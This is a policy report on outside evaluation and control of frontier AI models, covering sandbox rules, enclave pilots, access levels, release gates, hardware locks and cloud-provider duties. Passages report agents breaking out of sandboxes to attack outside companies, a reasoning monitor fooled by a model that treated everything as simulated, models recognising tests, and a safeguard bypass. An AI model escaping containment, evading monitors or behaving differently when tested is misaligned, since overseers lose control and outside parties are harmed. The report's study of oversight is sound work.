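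Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow similar rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. Testers should first have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that the challenge has a solution. The prompt should give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet may be false. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester decide together whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

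That decision depends on the quality of the monitoring. Anthropic found that its new live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. But the monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Testers should therefore also monitor network traffic. It shows where an agent is connecting, regardless of what the agent writes about its surroundings, and unusual traffic alerted AISI.

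### How regulators responded

In the United States, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta on 7 August about the risks of using unreleased models internally with reduced safeguards, even for testing.

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used the powers in late August, to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 11 September a spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

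In October it became known that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the investigation as the first enforcement test of the rules. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the AI Office's requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

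Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing. The exemption fits OpenAI's internal research model best, since the company never planned to sell it. It would be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU. The Commission can also argue that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the models' risks, and that an attack on an outside company is such a risk wherever it starts. If the exemption does apply, the EU could order a dangerous model off the market but would have little power over the testing during which the model first attacked an outside party.

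In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Several civil society groups urged EU leaders to also build the capacity to check what developers say about themselves. This is sensible, because Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and a regulator that only read companies' answers would have missed it too.

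On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open this month.

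## What pilot evaluations have done and what they cost in speed

The agents that attacked outside companies were running in software sandboxes. Researchers have separately tested hardware enclaves in four small trials since 2024, all using models that were already released. These trials are still the best evidence on whether a developer and a tester can use the same machine without revealing secrets to each other, and on how much longer a test takes when they do.

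### The GPT-2 trial of 2024

The exercise by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute used only five questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the institute supplied them from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

A researcher wrote the test code using dummy versions of the model and the questions, and both organisations approved it. Only that researcher received the results, and the enclave deleted everything else and shut down.

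The participants, all on one call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the test and run it. Moving the files, running GPT-2 and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner give a less exact figure of "under two hours". The report contains no score, though a 2019 model's answers to five questions would have meant little.

The trial exposed several details that would need to stay secret in an evaluation of a proprietary model. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, and Anthropic could read the institute's test code, though not its questions. Microsoft hosted the enclave and also ran one of the two services that verified it. Participants found the process too technical and asked for something like the padlock that browsers show for a secure website.

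### Gemini and two sets of private questions

A trial with real secrets followed less than two years later. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that outsiders had tested a proprietary Google model on questions Google could not see. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model that had been on sale for about a year, ran on one H100 in Google's cloud, next to an Intel processor with its own enclave.

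The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran one set of tests using questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. No model had ever processed the questions, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought a second private set, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

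According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see Gemini's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Because Google could not read the answers, it could not check them for smuggled data before they left the enclave. It had to rely on having approved the testers' code.

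In their technical paper on the pilot, Trask and colleagues admit that the testers could not inspect some of Google's code and that Google's own services verified the enclave's report. The uninspected code matters most for the secrecy of the testers' questions, because the code check was supposed to prove that nothing on Google's side could send them out. The testers still had to trust Google on both points, so the paper's description of the protection as a cryptographic guarantee is too strong for this pilot.

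The paper describes the equipment, the procedure and the gaps, but it does not report Gemini's scores, the number of questions, the running time or a measured slowdown. Its figure for the enclave's overhead, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article. Half of its 30 authors are affiliated with Google, and the rest belong to organisations that took part.

An outsider therefore can't use the paper to judge whether Gemini is safe. Its main result is that Google's security and legal staff agreed to put a proprietary model into the enclave, and MLCommons and Singapore's institute agreed to put in unreleased questions. The GPT-2 trial could not show that organizations would agree to this, because no participant risked exposing anything confidential.

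### GLM-5.1 with access to its internals

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank on AI policy, tested a much larger model with deeper access. It ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave across eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It also attached vllm-lens, the UK institute's open-source software for recording a model's activations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the test. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in showing that it worked.

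Pour Demain's design lets testers copy activations, alter them to steer the model, see which specialised parts handle each token, and calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output. Other controls restrict and record what the testers take out. The design is in line with Tlaie and Farrell's 2025 call for outside tests that go deeper than black-box access. Alejandro Tlaie also worked on this test.

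In ordinary use, the enclave made GLM-5.1 take 6.7% longer, near the top of the 5 to 7% that McCann-Sayles and Verma consider normal. With vllm-lens attached, the model took 33.4% longer. They report the second slowdown as 33 to 38% for GLM-5.1, but their detailed figures suggest the 38% comes from another model, which they don't name.

The slowdown is larger with vllm-lens because of how the processor and the GPUs share the work. The processor normally sends a GPU a separate instruction for each operation, and producing one token takes hundreds of operations. vLLM, a common program for running language models, records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. An enclave encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU, so it adds little delay when there are few instructions.

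vllm-lens uses small pieces of code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. A replayed recording skips that code, so testers have to turn the recordings off. The processor then goes back to sending hundreds of instructions per token, and each one has to cross the encrypted link.

McCann-Sayles and Verma checked this explanation by turning off the recordings without attaching vllm-lens. These timings appear to come from the unnamed model:

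| Configuration | Without an enclave | With an enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings on | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11% |
| Recordings off | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33% |
| Recordings off, vllm-lens attached | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38% |

Turning off the recordings reproduced most of the slowdown. The time added by the enclave rose from about 0.05 to 0.53 seconds, which supports the idea that the delay depends on how often instructions cross the link.

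Turning off the recordings made the model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave. The slowest configuration took almost five times as long as the fastest, and the enclave accounts for only part of that difference. An institute that used vllm-lens in an air-gapped facility without enclaves would still face most of the delay. Developers could reduce the delay by turning off the recordings only for the layers that testers want to examine, but vllm-lens doesn't do this yet.

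The test is good evidence that existing research tools can work on a very large model inside an enclave. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because anyone can download GLM-5.1. The H200 is also from the same generation as the H100, which doesn't encrypt the direct links between GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma do not explain how they protected traffic among the eight chips.

### A compressed Llama on ordinary processors

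Four researchers at the University of Cambridge built the prototype for *Attestable Audits*, with no developer or regulator involved. In an optional first step of their protocol, an enclave compresses a model that is too large to test and signs a statement that the compressed version came from the full one.

A new enclave then runs the test and publishes one overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to the exact model, code and questions. When customers later use the model, another enclave can attach to each answer proof that the tested model produced it.

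The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU, so the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

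| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary processor, but it cost more than twice as much because it needed a larger machine, part of which was unavailable for running the model. Running without a GPU raised the cost far more. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The ratio of 21.7 in the paper's summary compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.

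Accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower in the enclave than on the GPU. The researchers attribute the drop to compression and a shorter context, which meant the model could take in less text at once. The compressed model did about as well on the ordinary processor as in the enclave, so the enclave itself can't be the cause.

The loss of accuracy is a problem for the protocol because a signed statement can prove that an enclave compressed Heron to produce the model under test, but not that both versions behave alike. If the compressed version is worse at biology, the institute could underestimate the danger of the full version that customers will use. An enclave with a GPU would often make compression unnecessary, and the researchers expect it to reduce the overhead to about five times the running time on an ordinary GPU.

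### Slowdowns on newer chips

The figure of about 5% is too low as a general rule. Phala, which offers enclave computing, hosts a study of NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs that found speed losses of 13 to 22% when ordinary models generate text. *Mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, lost up to 25%. Loading a model with 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds with the default software, although the hardware could move the data in well under a minute.

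The various studies report slowdowns in different ways. If a model produces 25% fewer tokens per second, the same job takes 33% longer. Assuming that the B300 losses refer to tokens per second, the results compare as follows:

| Source | Hardware | What ran | Extra time from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits* | Processor only | Compressed Llama | 11% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Eight H200 GPUs | GLM-5.1 in ordinary use | 7% |
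| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Eight H200 GPUs | GLM-5.1 with vllm-lens | 33% |
| Phala | B300 | Ordinary models | 15 to 28% |
| Phala | B300 | Mixture-of-experts models | Up to 33% |

Ordinary use on a B300 can lose as much speed as recording activations does on H200s. According to the study, newer GPUs speed up nearly everything except the encrypted traffic, so that traffic takes up a growing share of the total time. The same software lost about 10% of its speed on a slower NVIDIA GPU and about 26% on the B300. NVIDIA would have to speed up the encrypted link to reverse this trend.

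These slowdowns hardly matter for a short test. A thousand answers of a thousand tokens each would take 83 minutes at the GPU speed in *Attestable Audits*, and a 33% slowdown would add less than half an hour. The same answers would take more than six days in the enclave without a GPU. Larger models and long agent runs need much more computing. If the institute had planned five full days of GPU use, the same slowdown would add more than a day and a half, a serious loss for testers who sometimes have less than a week.

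### How deeply the testers could look

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside testers. Each level covers how much of the model testers can inspect, what the developer tells them, and how much time they get. Each level adds to the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, answers and written reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | Instructions given to the model, topics in its training data, details of its safeguards | At least 20 |
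| AL2 | Token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and training on the testers' own data | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Full access to activations and other internals, with custom methods of training | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 |

Charnock and colleagues link these levels to the EU code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it precisely. They read AL1 as the minimum under the code, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as more experimental, though they accept that others could read the code differently. Their account of AL1 is inconsistent, because they say that testers at this level have too little time to design new tests but allow them at least 20 days.

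The Gemini pilot gave testers black-box access. The paper does not mention access to the model's written reasoning or to a version without safeguards, so the pilot may not have met even AL1. The UK institute gets deeper access to some unreleased models without using enclaves. So far, enclaves have made an ordinary test more private but have not given testers deeper access to a proprietary model.

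Pour Demain had deeper access, but to an open-weight model that anyone could already inspect. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers had not yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. None of these trials did so either. Trask and colleagues write that the evaluators who get direct access to weights are mainly those with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees.

Deep access is becoming more important because models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need white-box access to counter this, including when a model's written reasoning shows no sign that it has recognised the test. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from better access, but its argument is convincing because testers who see only text can't easily tell good behaviour from behaviour put on for the test.

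*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes an enclave in which testers would use a standard interface to study a model's internals without seeing the raw parameters. According to the proposal, the enclaves are ready for use, but somebody still has to build and test the interface. The GLM-5.1 test suggests that building it is feasible, since existing software already did part of the job.

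Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is feasible today and expect existing safeguards to handle the remaining risks. That seems plausible for token probabilities, which are just another kind of output. Training the model on the testers' own data is harder to judge because none of the four trials included it in an enclave. Deeper access also takes more time to use, so five days of AL3 may give testers less than it seems.

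### Whether people or computers cause the delay

Trask and colleagues say that the main bottleneck has shifted from computing overhead to the human work of legal agreements and code review. They base this on the GPT-2 trial, in which moving the files and computing took 4% of the time.

That trial is weak evidence for such a general claim. It used a tiny model and five questions, so the computing was bound to be quick. The other 27 minutes don't include the work done before the call. Trask and colleagues listed the time needed to obtain each organisation's approval as one of their measures, but their report gives no figure for it. Weeks of negotiation, unlike half an hour on a call, would be a bottleneck, but neither the 2024 report nor the 2026 paper gives the length of the negotiations.

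The measured slowdowns support the claim better. An institute can usually tolerate a third more computing time, and it could rent more GPUs if necessary. The claim fails where GPU enclaves aren't available, because at the speed reported in *Attestable Audits*, even 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours.

Engineering also causes delays, as when Google had difficulty rewriting its code for inspection. Larger tests bring new problems for engineers to solve. The GPT-2 report warns that the timing of messages between many GPUs could reveal a model's design.

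A developer may also not want a test. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's projects so far, the companies could refuse any question a researcher proposed. They want laws that would require companies to accept important research anyway. Such a law would shorten the argument about whether to hold a test, but the code review would remain, and a company forced to hand over Heron would probably read the institute's code even more slowly.

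Some of the human work could get faster with practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest that testers and developers follow common standards, so they don't have to negotiate every detail, and that developers appoint one person to coordinate each test. A regulator could go further and have developers approve its standard test program once a year. Then only the changes would need review when a new model arrives.

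AI might take over some of the checking. The prototype in *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* puts an open-source language model in an enclave, where it carries out instructions both sides have agreed on and can read material that neither side wants to show the other. For example, it could search the company's private code for anything that transmits data. But the company could hide text in its code that misleads the model, so for now the approach is better suited to helping human reviewers than to replacing them.

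The finding is probably right for a short question-and-answer test on a model that fits on one GPU. Nobody has shown that it holds for weeks of work with a very large model. Computing and engineering would cost much more in that case, though the code would also take longer to review.

### What nobody has tried

No pilot has put a developer's largest closed model in an enclave. Pilots have used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model, and GLM-5.1, a large public one. To test the largest closed models, engineers would have to both protect real secrets and do so across many chips.

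Everyone who took part also wanted the trials to succeed. None of the published accounts describes an attempt to cheat, such as a developer submitting a more cautious model or a tester hiding pieces of the weights among the answers. This is a large gap, because enclaves are meant for people who don't trust each other. Researchers could fill it fairly cheaply by using a public model and paying one team to steal from the other.

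No regulator with the power to compel a test has taken part either. The UK and Singaporean institutes worked with companies that had agreed to the tests, and the EU's AI Office was not involved. The enclaves ran on commercial platforms, not in a government facility, and no decision to release a model depended on the results. A company might be less cooperative if a bad score could delay its product.

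None of the four trials has tested an agent that can run commands, either. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cybersecurity tests safer, because a model that altered its sandbox would change the enclave's hash, which would halt the machine. This seems doubtful. The hash normally covers what the enclave loaded at the start, so other software would have to keep checking for later changes. A hash check also wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out by exploiting a package service outside their sandbox.

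## Control over a model after the test ends

When the institute has finished testing Heron, it deletes its copy, but the company still has the original and can run, modify, sell or publish it. The enclave, the air gap and the cap on outgoing data protected the institute's copy for a few weeks, but they don't restrict what the company does with the original.

A test therefore limits the use of Heron only if the company has to wait for the result before releasing the model, or if every usable copy is locked so that it runs only under agreed conditions. A single unlocked copy, perhaps on an old backup disk, makes the locks on the others useless. The company could also train Heron further after the test and release a version that no outsider has examined, so the conditions have to cover modified versions too.

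### Release gates

A *release gate* is a rule that bars developers from releasing a model until it passes a test or receives approval. In the United States, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes close to one, because it would ban developers from deploying an advanced system unless they complied with the Energy Department's testing programme. But complying mostly means taking part and giving officials what they request, so a developer with a bad result might still be free to release its model. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a summary of the bill, the energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for a permanent framework. That plan could include a stricter rule. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

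Officials are not blocking model releases under the federal testing centre's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

The US government informally reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its wider launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that the White House cleared a wider launch about two weeks later, after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's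 executives. The process was quick, but outsiders can't tell what result would have kept GPT-5.6 off the market. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Approval before release is not enough if testers miss something. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of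 cases.

The government could recall Fable 5 only because Anthropic had kept the weights. But the recall may not have made anyone safer. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the recall removed an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere. Officials who decide whether a model can be released should therefore compare it with those already available.

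Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set by law. The company has since promised officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, but it has not promised to wait for the officials' approval.

Congress is also considering a bill that would let the government order developers to stop models after release. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it.

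### Staged release and Project Glasswing

A developer can also release a model to a few chosen partners first. In early April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The aim was to let defenders fix their software before attackers had a similar model. By late May, the partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

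Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Each partner must meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic later released one underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI has a similar plan for its most dangerous cyber, biology and chemistry capabilities.

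The test could lead directly to a staged release of Heron. If the institute found that Heron was dangerous only without its biology filters, the company could sell the filtered version and reserve the unfiltered one for vaccine researchers it had vetted. The company would keep the weights and could cut off a partner that misused the model.

This control weakens as the number of partners grows. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber tools, and it can't supervise that many as closely as 50. Even when the early group was small, outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, partly through a contractor's employee.

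The head start is also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol the same month, and Roytburg and Nolan describe it as only slightly behind Mythos 5. Partners can use a few months to find flaws, but fixing them takes longer, and Anthropic says checking and patching are now the bottleneck.

Choosing which partners get early access also gives developers power, and Executive Order 14409 lets them share that choice with the US government. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an opinion piece from a Brussels think tank, complains that the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking Anthropic for a place in Glasswing. A public test could make the choice fairer if the institute also published criteria for who gets early access.

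### A working lock on a small model

If the company wants customers to run Heron on their own machines, it needs a technical control that stays with the weights. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, and Mithril Security, a start-up that works on enclaves, built a small prototype of such a control. It has two parties: a "custodian", who owns a model, and a "borrower", who wants to run it but must not get the weights.

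Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a procedure for lending a model. The custodian ships the borrower a server with an enclave but no model. When the borrower starts the server, the custodian checks the enclave's attestation report and then sends the encrypted model.

The custodian also sets a quota of requests. Before answering each request, the enclave checks with the custodian's server whether the user has any left. This lets the custodian track how much the borrower uses the model. A user who reaches the limit has to ask for more.

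The same check works as an off-switch. If the custodian shuts down its server, the enclave receives no approval and stops answering. The borrower can't get around this by unplugging the network cable, because the enclave treats a missing reply as a refusal.

The developers demonstrated the quota and the off-switch on an Intel processor with COVIDNet, a model that checks chest X-rays for signs of Covid-19. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes the prototype as not necessarily ready for use, because it ran on ordinary processors and some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures. Mithril no longer maintains BlindAI, the software the prototype was built on, and has moved its work to a successor that supports GPUs.

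The quota limits the number of questions people ask but not their content. One answer about a pathogen could do more harm than a million answers about cooking, so Heron would still need its filters inside the enclave.

The prototype also protects a developer from its customers, which is not a regulator's main need. The custodian holds the off-switch and an unlocked original model. To restrain the company, the institute would have to run the approving server itself or share control of it, and the original model would also need a lock.

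### The FlexHEG proposal

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose chips that could lock the original model. The mechanism, which they call a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (FlexHEG), is a design, and they present many of its uses as rough sketches.

The manufacturer would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case, together with a second chip called the *guarantee processor*. If anyone tried to open the case, sensors would trigger deletion of the secret keys. The case could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses in it.

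All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. If the company trained Heron on such chips, the guarantee processors could block the release of the weights unless they were encrypted for particular other FlexHEG devices. A customer with one of those devices could run Heron but not copy it or remove its filters. If the institute required a test first, the devices could block Heron from running until they received the institute's signed approval.

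The devices would also keep signed records, which Petrie and colleagues call receipts. A receipt might show how much computing went into a model or which devices had received its weights. Devices could combine many receipts into one short statement, for example that Heron had never left an approved group of machines. The institute could check that statement without seeing the company's other work.

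The authority could shut down a model by declining to renew a licence that the device needs to run. The device would stop when its current licence expired, whatever the owner did. A stop signal would be unreliable, because the machine's owner could block incoming messages. The length of the licence determines how quickly the device stops. With a 30-day licence, Heron could keep running for up to 30 days after the authority's decision, while the Mithril prototype stops at the next request.

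The company must use FlexHEG chips from the start of training for this arrangement to meet the condition that every copy be locked. If it trained Heron on ordinary chips and encrypted the weights afterwards, it could keep an unlocked copy that the FlexHEG chips could not detect.

A chip also can't enforce some restrictions. The hardware can't detect whether somebody wants to repair a software flaw or exploit it. A developer might get around a limit on model size by dividing one system into several smaller models, though this would probably make the system less capable.

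Parts of the design exist in 2026. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that GPU enclaves did not support work across several GPUs, but NVIDIA's newer products extend them to eight GPUs and, in one system, to a rack of 72. Existing enclaves can also check software before releasing a key, as the Mithril prototype did. But physical attacks have defeated current enclaves, and a lock on a customer's premises has to withstand them. Petrie and colleagues expected strong physical protection and good verification methods to take several years. They suggested starting with modified network cards, tamper-evident seals and security cameras. These measures would suit a few well-guarded data centres better than thousands of customers.

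### Duties on cloud providers

Few organisations own enough chips to run the largest models, and many rent computing power instead. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that the companies renting out this computing power should help enforce rules on AI, much as banks help enforce rules on money laundering.

They propose requiring providers to protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify what customers tell regulators, and refuse service to those who break the rules. If the institute rejected Heron, for example, a provider could decline to host it.

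Providers can already do part of this. They know whom they bill and how heavily each customer uses the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish training a large model from running one, and to estimate how much computing a job takes. Providers can't tell from this information which model a customer is running or whether anyone has tested it. To find out, they would need access to the customer's code and data, or the customer would have to prove it with an enclave's attestation. But enclaves also hide the customer's work from the provider, which makes other kinds of monitoring harder.

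Providers also have conflicts of interest. Google and Microsoft develop leading models themselves, and Amazon and Google supply computing to Anthropic. A provider might hesitate to cut off its own laboratory or one of its largest customers. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover a company's use of its own data centres too, but someone outside the company would then have to check its reports.

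The legal basis for the American case study no longer exists. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had begun to require providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*).

### Four difficult cases

Each method depends on somebody's cooperation or on control of the hardware, so its value varies with who has the model.

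| Method | Developer publishes the weights | Foreign developer | Thief | Company uses the model only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Works before publication only | Works if the developer needs access to the market | No effect | No effect unless the law covers internal use |
| Staged release | Ends at publication | Depends on the developer's consent | No protection for the original | Does not apply |
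| Weights locked to chips | Incompatible with ordinary publication | Works only on chips with the lock | Strong, if no unlocked copy exists | Could work if the company's own chips enforce the rules |
| Duties on cloud providers | Limits large-scale use on regulated clouds | Works if the developer rents from a regulated provider | Makes it harder to rent enough computing power | Weak if the company owns its data centres |

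DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published its model weights. Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but CEPS points out that people could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face. The EU requires foreign developers that sell there to appoint a representative, but the representative has no control over copies on other people's computers. CEPS proposes putting duties on websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. That could slow the spread of a dangerous model if the sites acted before many people had downloaded it, but people could still share it through other websites and file-sharing networks.

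Locked weights protect best against theft, because a thief who took an encrypted copy of Heron could not run it on ordinary machines. The other methods leave the stolen model usable. A cloud provider that checked its customers might notice somebody renting thousands of GPUs under a false name, but those checks would not catch a hostile state that used its own data centres.

A model that a company uses only internally may never reach a release gate. This is a serious gap because the research model behind most of the intrusion at Hugging Face was one OpenAI never meant to release. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would require developers to maintain a framework covering the security of their weights and decisions about internal use. That would make companies state their rules, but it isn't an outside test. A law could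 instead require an outside test before a company gives a new model to its own staff or connects it to the internet. Inspectors would then need to learn that the model exists, and records of computing use could help.

### Abuse, outages and open models

The strongest reason to hesitate over these controls is that a government could use them against companies or people it dislikes. The events of June make this a practical concern. An official could use chip licences to shut down a company's computers without going to court first.

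Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the potential for abuse. They suggest requiring several major states to approve each rule, or having the devices only report on compliance and leaving enforcement to ordinary law. Devices could also have a set of allowed uses that no authority could withdraw. These safeguards are good in principle, but Petrie and colleagues admit that early devices probably couldn't prevent later updates from removing them, and that those in power might not agree to limit themselves. A reporting-only system is therefore the safer place to start, although it would not stop a company willing to break the law.

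Central control also creates a single point of failure. In the Mithril prototype, a fault in the custodian's server would stop the model for everybody, and anyone who stole the licence-signing key could approve any machine. Several authorities could share the job. If any one of five can issue a licence, an outage at one does little harm, but a single corrupt or hacked authority can approve a dangerous model. If all five must sign, any of them can shut everyone down. Requiring three of the five would be a reasonable compromise.

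Open-weight models pose a more basic problem, because people want the weights in order to inspect and change them. An encrypted copy that runs only on approved chips would let people use the model privately and locally, but not inspect or change it. If a duty to keep an off-switch, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, applied to open models, it would effectively ban publishing them, because no developer can switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

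Petrie and colleagues reply that chip controls could be limited to the models that need the most computing, and that small clusters could be exempt. Most open-weight work would then continue as before. But the exemption may not protect the best open models. CEPS cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the top closed model only 3.3% ahead of the top open one on a popular ranking. A pre-publication test limited to models that might give attackers something they can't already get would do less damage than locking every advanced chip. It would still delay some useful releases, and open developers would need a prompt decision and a way to appeal.

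## Costs and benefits for developers

If the institute tests Heron on its own machines, the company risks exposing its trade secrets, loses sales while it waits, and may have to let officials influence who gets the model first. In return, the company could get a result that customers believe and an early warning of faults that its own staff missed.

### Trade secrets and a second copy of the weights

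Heron's weights are valuable, but Bucknall and colleagues list other valuable secrets. They cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned how the company built Heron could therefore save a lot of money without stealing the weights. Human feedback for training is also expensive to collect, and a description of Heron's safeguards would help people get around them.

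Companies also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. Outsiders who saw the training data might find copyrighted or private material in it. A company that planned to swap models would want to hide which version it submits. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would let the institute track versions without learning anything about Heron's design.

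Keeping a copy of the weights at the institute gives thieves a second target. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has a 1% chance of having its weights stolen in any year. If the institute is equally secure, keeping a copy there for one month raises the total risk for that year by about a twelfth. If theft from the institute is ten times as likely, the same month nearly doubles the risk. The added risk therefore depends on both how secure the institute is and how soon it deletes its copy.

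Attackers target trusted partners. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which hackers stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large amounts of customer data. A tester's login could be just as useful to a thief, although this case did not involve testing AI models.

### RUSI's access-risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues' study for RUSI, published in May 2026, includes a matrix of the risks of each kind of access. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all. Participants included staff from leading developers, and Google supported the project. They based the ratings on published research, known incidents and expert opinion, and call them indicative.

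They use seven categories of risk:

- Model theft, which includes copying a model through distillation.
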